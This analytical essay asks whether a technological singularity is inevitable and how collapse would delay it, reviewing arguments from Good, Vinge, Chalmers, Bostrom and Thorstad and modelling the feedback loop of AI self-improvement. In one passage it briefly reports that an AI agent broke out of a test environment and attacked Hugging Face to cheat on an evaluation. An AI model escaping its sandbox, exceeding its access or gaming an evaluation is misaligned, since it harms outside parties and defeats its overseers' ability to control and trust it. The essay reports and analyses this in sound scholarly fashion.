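# Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable, and How Would Civilisational Collapse Change Its Timing?

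## What do "singularity", "inevitable" and "collapse" mean here?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical episode in which machine intelligence rises quickly from roughly human level to far above it, because AI systems take over the work of designing better AI systems. Writers on the subject disagree about whether and when this can happen, but many believe that a singularity will eventually come if civilisation does not destroy itself. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* that "unless we destroy ourselves first, superhuman AI is going to happen". He argued that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics do not prevent.

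The claim is hard to disprove. It is conditional, so a world that destroys itself does not count against it, and it sets no date, so no amount of waiting does either. But planners need to know how long a singularity would take in a world that avoids catastrophe, and how much a nuclear war, a famine, a pandemic, an oil shortage or the loss of the world's chip factories would delay it. Answering either question requires defining the terms first.

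### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to this mathematical meaning, with the rate of progress in place of the function.

The borrowing goes back at least to the 1950s. Ulam's memorial essay *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. The same paragraph, which gave the subject its name, also contains an early version of the opposite outcome, in which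 a civilisation loses interest in science and stops advancing. Later writers seldom quote the sentence just before the one about the singularity, in which von Neumann worries that people may stop valuing science and that "the present curiosities in science may cease".

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough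 to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition often omitted when the passage is quoted.

Good also had to answer people who saw no point in the project, such as B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. He gave no calculation for that guess. If the step up from human level costs a thousand times as much, or keeps getting more expensive, human-level AI can arrive without an intelligence explosion. Good also thought, as his opening sentence says, that human survival depended on building the machine early, whereas Altman makes the machine depend on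 our survival.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Without such intelligence, he thought, accelerating technology would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He thought it might come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", from people working so closely with computers that they become superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain. He called the event a singularity because "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition concerns the limits of prediction and does not require anything to become infinite.

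### One sense out of several

People had blended the different meanings of "singularity" so much that Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, complained of "Singularity paste" and sorted the meanings into three schools.

- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form it adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
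- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that a future with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from anything before it. In its strong form, nobody can predict that future at all, because to know what a superhuman mind would do one would have to be as clever as it is.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

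The modest versions support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out, while the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might make forecasts for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, straight through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon view implies that such forecasts are impossible, while the intelligence-explosion view implies that they greatly underestimate the speed of progress. The schools also need different evidence. A century of smooth curves would support Kurzweil's view but provide very little evidence about whether Yudkowsky's average is above or below one.

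In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated a loose sense of the word (rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence actually go to infinity) and a core sense between them, which is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. To illustrate the strict sense, suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Because these intervals add up to four years, infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

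Physics rules that out, since the energy available to any computer is finite. Chalmers replies that very little depends on it. Human brains are probably far from the physical limits of information processing, so machine intelligence that grew well past them and then levelled off would still far exceed ours. The core sense of "singularity" doesn't require a speed explosion either, because machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster, or the reverse.

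From here on, "singularity" has its core meaning of a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by AI that improves AI. Human-level AI is at least as capable as a typical human across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is far beyond the best humans in nearly all of it; Chalmers's standard was AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Rapid" is a loose term. Chalmers allowed decades for each step above human level, and thought that years would not be unreasonable.

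Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion in which AI improves only software, one in which it must also improve chip technology, and one in which it must improve chip production as well. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays, because each cycle takes only as long as training a new model. The production loop has the longest, because it requires building new factories. An industrial collapse would therefore hinder an explosion that needs new chip factories more than one that needs only better software.

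People still use "singularity" in conflicting senses. In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same online. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both remarks. They came after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the AI had neither set its own goals nor shown that it could sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut it down.

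Neither Altman nor Jackson was using the core sense. Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a gradual process, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit" and each wonder soon becomes routine. Jackson's test was independence, which an intelligence explosion does not require, because it could run on AI that does exactly the research people assign to it. An escape from a test environment is little evidence either way. Altman's essay contains a much more relevant remark, that using AI tools to build better AI is "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though a feedback loop can exist without running away.

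### How strong is "inevitable"?

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as believing that an exponential law of progress proves the singularity is inevitable and close. Taken literally, "inevitable" means that the singularity will happen whatever else does. That claim is too strong to defend, because anything that killed everyone first would prevent it.

A more careful version says that a singularity is certain if research continues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle behind this the Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Short-term funding choices would then affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do. Bostrom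 acknowledged that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard for any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even though research went on. He also noted that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. This distinction matters for a singularity because somebody would have to set AI to work on AI and let it continue.

Conditional inevitability is the view that a singularity will come, at some unspecified date, if civilisation survives and research continues. Its defenders disagree about which exceptions to allow. Altman allows only self-destruction. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government is in deadly fear of it. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban ensures someone else gets there first. Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence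 will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and his examples are disaster, unwillingness and active prevention. Prinz (2013) condensed the position to "the singularity is inevitable barring defeaters". If the world deliberately gave up AI research for good, Vinge would be wrong, but Chalmers would not, because his claim allows for that exception.

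Chalmers saw that a clause like that could make the claim close to trivial, so he did not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity. If people were willing, able to work and free of disasters, and still could not build the machine, his thesis would be false. In an older argument, from a 1955 essay, von Neumann held that the branches of technology are so intertwined that in the long run only a total end to technological progress could hold back one of them. If he was right, AI cannot stand still for ever while the rest of science advances, so the condition "if research continues" is hard to meet only in part.

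Another version of the claim is that a singularity is very probable within a stated period. Only this version is refuted if the period ends without a singularity, and people who are confident of the conditional claim are often much less confident of this one. Chalmers was firm about what would happen "absent defeaters", but he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only somewhere over one-half.

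Bostrom remarked that believers in a singularity usually expect it to be both sudden and soon, and that these are logically quite distinct. An event can also be certain without being soon. By Bostrom's figures, people who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death for life would live about a thousand years on average, which implies a risk of roughly one in a thousand each year. Nine in ten of them would still be alive after a century, and more than a third after a millennium, yet all of them would eventually die. Similarly, a singularity could be conditionally inevitable and still be a thousand years away. Vinge said he would sometimes be more comfortable regarding it from that distance.

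The yearly chance in the example is a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates can change over time. A person's hazard rate for death is far higher at 90 than at 20, and the hazard rate of a singularity presumably rises as AI improves. It could also fall if each step of research were much harder than the last. If it fell fast enough, a civilisation could last forever without reaching a singularity. Even "certain in the end" therefore assumes that the yearly chance does not fall that fast.

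### Catastrophe, collapse, extinction, plateau

"Destroying ourselves" covers events with very different effects on the date of a singularity. A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage worldwide, whether or not civilisation survives. Bostrom's examples, which need not end the species, are an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and a pandemic that kills at least 95% of humanity but spares groups that quarantined themselves in time.

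"Collapse" here means a worldwide loss of industrial production, advanced research and large-scale government that leaves human survivors. This has no precedent. Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local, and that a local collapse matters little to humanity's long-run course if other advanced societies survive to continue where the failed ones left off. After a global collapse, no such societies would remain. Extinction is the only outcome after which humans can never try again. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible, and much of the case for eventual inevitability depends on that judgement.

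A plateau is a lasting halt in technological development short of a singularity, without a collapse. Vinge himself described one in which chip performance levels off because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work. People enjoy a golden age, but progress ends.

After a collapse, the date of a singularity would depend mainly on the recovery time, the years until industry and research are back at their earlier level. If a singularity were thirty years away when a collapse struck, and rebuilding took three hundred years, the wait would be about three hundred and thirty years. It could be shorter if survivors kept books and machines that helped them avoid old mistakes, or longer if another collapse interrupted the recovery.

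Bostrom arranged the possible futures of humanity into four families:

- **Extinction:** the species dies out.
- **Recurrent collapse:** advanced civilisation falls, regrows and falls again, without end.
- **Plateau:** technology levels off, at or somewhat above its present state, before it fundamentally alters human life.
- **Posthumanity:** technological or economic development changes the human condition radically, either abruptly, as in a singularity, or by a slow climb.

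The claim that a singularity will come unless we destroy ourselves leaves out much of this list. Its defenders have to rule out recurrent collapse, a plateau and a slow climb to posthumanity. Bostrom argued that a cycle of collapses will eventually end if every round carries some chance of posthumanity or extinction and that chance does not shrink too fast. He thought a plateau also becomes less likely over longer periods, though it could last longer than the cycle because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might maintain it. Even if he was right about both, any number of millennia could pass first, and his argument gives no reason to expect the abrupt route to posthumanity over the slow one.

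## If civilisation survives, must machines eventually match and pass human intelligence?

A civilisation could avoid extinction and collapse for ever and still never build a machine as intelligent as a person, if the task were impossible or simply too hard. Chalmers broke the case for a singularity into numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. With his abbreviations spelled out, the steps are:

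1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which Chalmers rounded to centuries, allowing an extra century or so. He deliberately chose long periods because a claim about centuries is much easier to defend than one about decades, the timescale most advocates of a singularity used. The argument could therefore be sound even if the wait ran past 2300.

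The first two premises are about whether machines can match and then pass human intelligence. Premise 3 depends on whether cleverer machines are proportionately better at designing machines.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" rests on the idea that someone who is able to do a thing will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the machine, or a desire to prevent it. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Inability does not count as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be trivial.

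Chalmers admits that the line between an unfavourable circumstance and a lack of capacity is blurred in one case. Suppose human-level AI needed more electricity than the planet can supply. That could count as an unfavourable circumstance, which would leave the argument intact, or it could mean that people never had the capacity, which would make premise 1 false. He thinks this matters little for his purposes, but it matters more to anyone who wants to test the claim, because a defender could blame every failure on insufficient resources and never give it up.

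### Copying the brain

The main support for premise 1 is an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. According to this argument, the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. People will be able to emulate this machine before long. An emulation would behave much as a person does, so it would count as human-level AI. Therefore, absent defeaters, human-level AI will come before long.

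The argument depends mostly on the claim that people will have the capacity to simulate a brain. Chalmers supports this claim partly by pointing to steady progress in biology and computing, and partly with the principle that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. But a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain might need more computing power than anyone could ever build, so in practice the argument works only if a coarser model, of cells and their connections, is good enough.

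Some critics denied that a brain could be emulated even in principle. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the preface to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, lists among them the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who held that no simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replied with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He thought people would very probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. On these estimates, complexity would delay emulation until about 2300, and would prevent it only if the brain has some indispensable detail that no computer can simulate.

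The older objections are about the nature of the mind. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that such a sentence is true while a machine bound by the system cannot, so no machine is equal to a mind. The usual reply is that a person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose also held that human thought goes beyond any algorithm, and attributed this to quantum processes in the brain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules.

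Chalmers believes that all these arguments fail, but his main reply doesn't depend on their failing. He argues that a singularity doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer program. If the brain exploits special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that exploit them too, and if it works below the level of symbols, they could build artificial networks that do the same. This seems right, but if Penrose were correct, the digital computer industry would be building the wrong kind of machine, and human-level AI would have to wait for a new one.

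Selmer Bringsjord argued in the symposium that a machine limited to what ordinary computers can compute could never create one that exceeds those limits. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the limits, so intelligence could still grow a great deal without exceeding them. An AI that could handle physical materials might also assemble a device that exceeds the limits.

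John Searle and Ned Block accepted that an emulation might behave just like a person but denied that this would give it a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. That measure is enough here, because whether and when a singularity comes depends on what machines can do, such as designing better chips, even if they understand nothing.

Some critics argue that intelligence depends on a body or culture. A similar reply is that engineers could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this stronger claim but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

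### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument for premise 1 is based on evolution, which produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People can plan, so they ought to be able to produce it too, and much faster.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from the evolution of human intelligence. The first is that evolution's success is evidence that the problem is not very hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer.

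Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computing power. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom raised to 10²⁵ to include all other animals. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, which brings the total to 10³⁷ operations per second. Depending on how detailed the neuron model is, the estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a century would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

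Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the long contest between parasites and immune systems and the repeated production of mutations that are always fatal. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubted that this version of the argument could succeed.

Both versions also assume that intelligence did not need extraordinary luck to evolve, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any intelligent observers would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose nearly everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, since planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe them.

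Researchers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which many observers exist, so it strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Sampling Assumption instead treats you as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. The case then depends on the details of natural history, some of which suggest that intelligence evolves easily and some that it doesn't. Intelligence took about 4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion years for which Earth can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if it usually evolved much faster than that, our late arrival would be odd, so it probably takes far longer on average and never evolves on most planets.

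Other details are more encouraging. Crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses evolved advanced mental abilities separately, which suggests that the evolution of fairly clever animals from primitive nervous systems was not a fluke. The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain a second argument, based on timing. If people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we look only at those who succeed, all the very hard locks take about equally long, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so very improbable steps in our past were probably about a billion years apart. That allows for a handful of such steps, not hundreds, and for at most one in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

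The evolution of intelligence could still have depended on an earlier, unrecognised piece of luck, perhaps an obscure feature of the common ancestor of humans and octopuses. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. Chalmers took these doubts seriously enough that in 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role and relied mainly on emulation.

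### Past the human level

Premise 2 depends on the method that produces the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, improving the method will soon produce a more intelligent system.

Not every method is extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to produce geniuses by doing it better. Emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation of a brain is only a more faithful copy. So emulation, the method that best supports premise 1, gives the least support to premise 2. Chalmers replies that emulated brains could speed up the search for an extendible method, because they could run on faster hardware, work in large groups and submit to experiments. Machine learning is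 extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers agreed, but pointed out that premise 2 needs only a small extension, enough to surpass the most intelligent human. The premise fails only if humans are at or very near the limit of possible intelligence, or at a peak from which no easy path leads higher. Evolution isn't directed toward intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had stopped exactly there. Igor Aleksander thought that designing a mind greater than our own would require complete knowledge of human psychology, but people can build a learning system without understanding the human mind, and the system need not resemble one.

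### Does the argument prove too much?

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objected that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. The objection relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings could run so many simulated worlds that simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. If a singularity is likely, then, it has probably already happened, and we live in a simulation it produced. Our creators would not want us to build a superintelligence that could threaten them, and would destroy us before we could. Prinz also infers that if we are not simulated, a singularity is not going to happen.

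Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument, but he rejects its last step, that our creators would shut our simulation down. Scientists today leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. Superintelligent beings would probably run millions of worlds in the same way, without watching most of them. A simulation that nobody watches has few ways to affect anything outside itself, so its owners would have little reason to shut it down. Both this argument and Prinz's are guesses about how beings unlike any we know would behave. The inference from "we are not simulated" to "no singularity" is also speculative, because superintelligent beings might have no interest in simulating people like us.

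Chalmers has a simpler reply, which works even if Prinz is right about the creators. His claim holds only if there are no defeaters, and being switched off would be a disaster, which counts as one. Prinz also suggested that we may destroy ourselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons, and Chalmers left that possibility open for the same reason.

### Can a problem be too hard for ever?

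The arguments from emulation and evolution are specific to intelligence. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture offers a more general reason for confidence. The conjecture is that continued research eventually yields every important capability that technology could provide. A neglected capability would still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding had made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort was enough.

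Apart from refusals and bans, the conjecture fails only if some possible technology is too hard to achieve with any amount of effort. Bostrom thinks most claims that a technology is difficult do not show this. If a problem can be broken into feasible steps, having many steps makes the work long but not impossible. A thousand steps of ten years each would produce the technology after ten thousand years. He asks people who think a technology will never arrive whether they would say the same about the next 200 years, or the next 10,000.

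Difficulty could stop progress altogether only if it could not be split up in this way. The obstacle Bostrom describes is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can reach by trial and error or test part by part. Some people have argued that such barriers exist. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that safety mechanisms add complexity, which creates new ways for things to go wrong. For example, a site that hires more guards has more insiders whom an attacker could recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier.

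Bostrom replied that a barrier in one technology would not be enough, because every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, would have to be blocked, which he thought unlikely. This is a good answer to his own question, which was whether humanity would radically change its condition by any means at all. It is a weaker argument for a singularity in the core sense, which requires AI. Progress in biotechnology would bring one about only if biologically enhanced people went on to build the AI.

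Evolution provides a better reply, because every ancestor of the human brain had to work well enough for its owner to survive and reproduce. Trial and error can therefore follow at least one path of small, workable changes to human-level intelligence. Even if evolution was lucky to find that path, it shows that nobody has to get the whole system right at once. Machine learning also works by small changes. A training program repeatedly makes slight adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and no engineer has to specify the finished design in advance. Neither fact guarantees that small changes can lead to intelligence far above ours, and evolution has left no examples of it.

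Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. This describes the conjecture well, because no experiment could refute a claim about indefinitely prolonged effort. It describes Premise 1 much less well, since people can test whether machines can do intellectual work.

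### The evidence from 2026

In 2010, Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it has arrived. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

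Chen and colleagues compare machines with an individual human being. No person knows everything or masters every task, so they do not require a machine to. They use three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models already met both tiers. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make, so a machine can equal a typical human without reaching it.

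They also answer common objections. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent. The models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking did his work almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A philosopher on Leiter Reports (2026) was less convinced, and thought it more useful to ask whether the models contain interpretable algorithms and systematic models of the world. Research on this is mixed so far. What happens inside the models matters a great deal for whether they understand anything and for predicting where they will fail, but it doesn't decide premise 1, because Chalmers chose a behavioural measure.

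A more practical reservation is that machines may not cover the full range of human work. Human-level AI, as defined earlier, has to handle nearly all intellectual work, including a lot of tedious work with forms and spreadsheets as well as olympiad problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The result shows that a machine can do long stretches of ordinary office work, with failures, but not how a typical office worker would have scored.

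Even so, Premise 1 looks much stronger than it did in 2010. It used to rest on analogies with brains and evolution, but machines now do expert intellectual work across many fields. Whether they can do "nearly all" of it depends on their range and reliability, and their results have not shown the barriers that Lucas and Penrose predicted. Dreyfus's criticism has held up better, because today's language models are neural networks of the subsymbolic kind that Chalmers mentioned in reply to him, not collections of hand-written rules. Building them did not require emulating a brain or rerunning evolution. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes and doubted that direct programming would be the one to succeed.

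The success of machine learning also supports premise 2, since machine learning is an extendible method. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the same computer-use test and needed about 75 minutes per task, so Astra did better in roughly half the time. The bar in premise 2 is the most intelligent human, far above a typical office worker, and progress towards it is uneven. A model that can win an olympiad gold medal, which almost no human can do, may still get stuck on an online form.

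## Would human-level AI lead to runaway progress, or to diminishing returns?

An AI slightly better than the best human researcher would not yet be a superintelligence, but Chalmers's third premise is that it would lead to one. He supported this with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation could make its successor 10% more capable, fifty generations would multiply capability more than a hundredfold.

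Chalmers gave thin evidence for the thesis. He observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such a machine, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

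According to Bostrom, positive feedback leads to a singularity only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and does so for long enough to get far beyond the human level. Greater intelligence speeds up research, other things being equal, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more ability and more work.

### A model of the feedback loop

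A simple model makes the condition exact. Let A be the capability of AI, with A = 1 at the moment when AI takes over all AI research. Suppose that

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

The constant k is the growth rate at the start. The number a measures how much extra AI labour helps, so doubling A multiplies the research done in a year by 2^a. This labour can grow in quality or in quantity alone, since anyone with enough computers can copy a digital researcher in minutes. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so doubling A makes the next improvement of a given percentage take 2^b times as much work. Bostrom's condition is then a > b.

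Suppose A starts out growing at 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year. If a − b is 0.2, the first doubling takes about 11 months, the second a little under 10 and the third a little over 8. Each takes 13% less time than the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 1/(0.2 × 0.7), or about 7 years, in total. At that point the formula gives an infinite A. If a − b is −0.2, each doubling instead cuts the growth rate by about 13%.

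| a − b | Growth rate | Time until A is 1,000 | Time until A is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | rises, diverges after 7.1 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 0 | stays at 0.7 a year | 9.9 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | falls 13% with each doubling | 21 years | 106 years |
| −0.6 | falls 34% with each doubling | 148 years | about 9,500 years |

Better AI speeds up research in every row, because a can be well above zero in all of them. The rows differ only in whether this speedup outpaces the rising difficulty of research. A modest change in a − b lengthens the wait from years to millennia, although the bottom row overstates the delay, since people would presumably keep building more computers whether or not AI helped improve itself.

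The model also assumes that a and b never change, which is certainly false in the long run. Thorstad describes a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising, as in the top row. Population fitted that pattern well for much of the twentieth century, but then growth slowed. He cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

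Finite energy and materials would eventually stop AI's growth. Forethought estimated how much further AI could grow in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Software might become about 10¹² times as efficient before reaching its limits, better chip technology might add a factor of 10⁶, and building more chips with energy captured on Earth might add a factor of 10⁵. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 10²³, though all three estimates are very uncertain.

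Training time also limits the process. Developers need about three months to train a leading model. In the top row of the table, A passes a million about five months before the supposed moment of infinity, which is too little time for two ordinary training runs. Forethought therefore thinks a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, though it considers a rapid explosion over months plausible.

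### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe a and b directly, because AI has never done all of the research on AI. Researchers can instead estimate from history how much the technology improved each time research effort doubled. That ratio corresponds to a divided by b. A closed loop would speed up if the ratio is above one and slow down if it is below one.

For software, Forethought drew on estimates from the research group Epoch, which compared growth in research inputs with gains in computing efficiency across several areas of AI. Each doubling of inputs brought between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. After adjusting for other kinds of software progress, Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose work Forethought also used, estimated 1.2 doublings for every doubling of intellectual labour, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

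The central estimate is only just above the threshold, and the range is wide. If b is 1, a ratio of 1.2 makes a − b equal to 0.2, which is the top row of the table. The low end of 0.4 corresponds to the bottom row, which gives 9,500 years. At the high end of 3.6, the model would diverge in under seven months.

Forethought put the chance that software improvements alone would keep speeding up at about 50%. Adding AI-designed chips raised it to about 75%, and adding automated chip factories to about 90%. Robots that can build robots and everything else a factory needs have roughly constant returns even if they never improve, because twice as many of them can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can compensate. Forethought acknowledges that these percentages are rough judgements. They leave out regulation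 and war, and are conditional on AI doing all the relevant work, which for chip factories includes mining and construction.

Leaving aside human bottlenecks, the evidence slightly favours acceleration in software and favours it more clearly once hardware is included, though the more reliable feedback loops are also slower.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks this sort of evidence falls far short of what the hypothesis needs, because he considers sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

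He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and every catch after that takes longer. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In computing, according to an economic review, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because discoveries get scarcer no matter who does the research.

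The semiconductor figures are less discouraging than they look, because chips improved much faster than ideas got harder to find. The research effort required rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, close to Forethought's own figure for hardware, which uses computing power per dollar. If the chips had been doing the research, and their contribution had grown in line with their power, progress would have accelerated.

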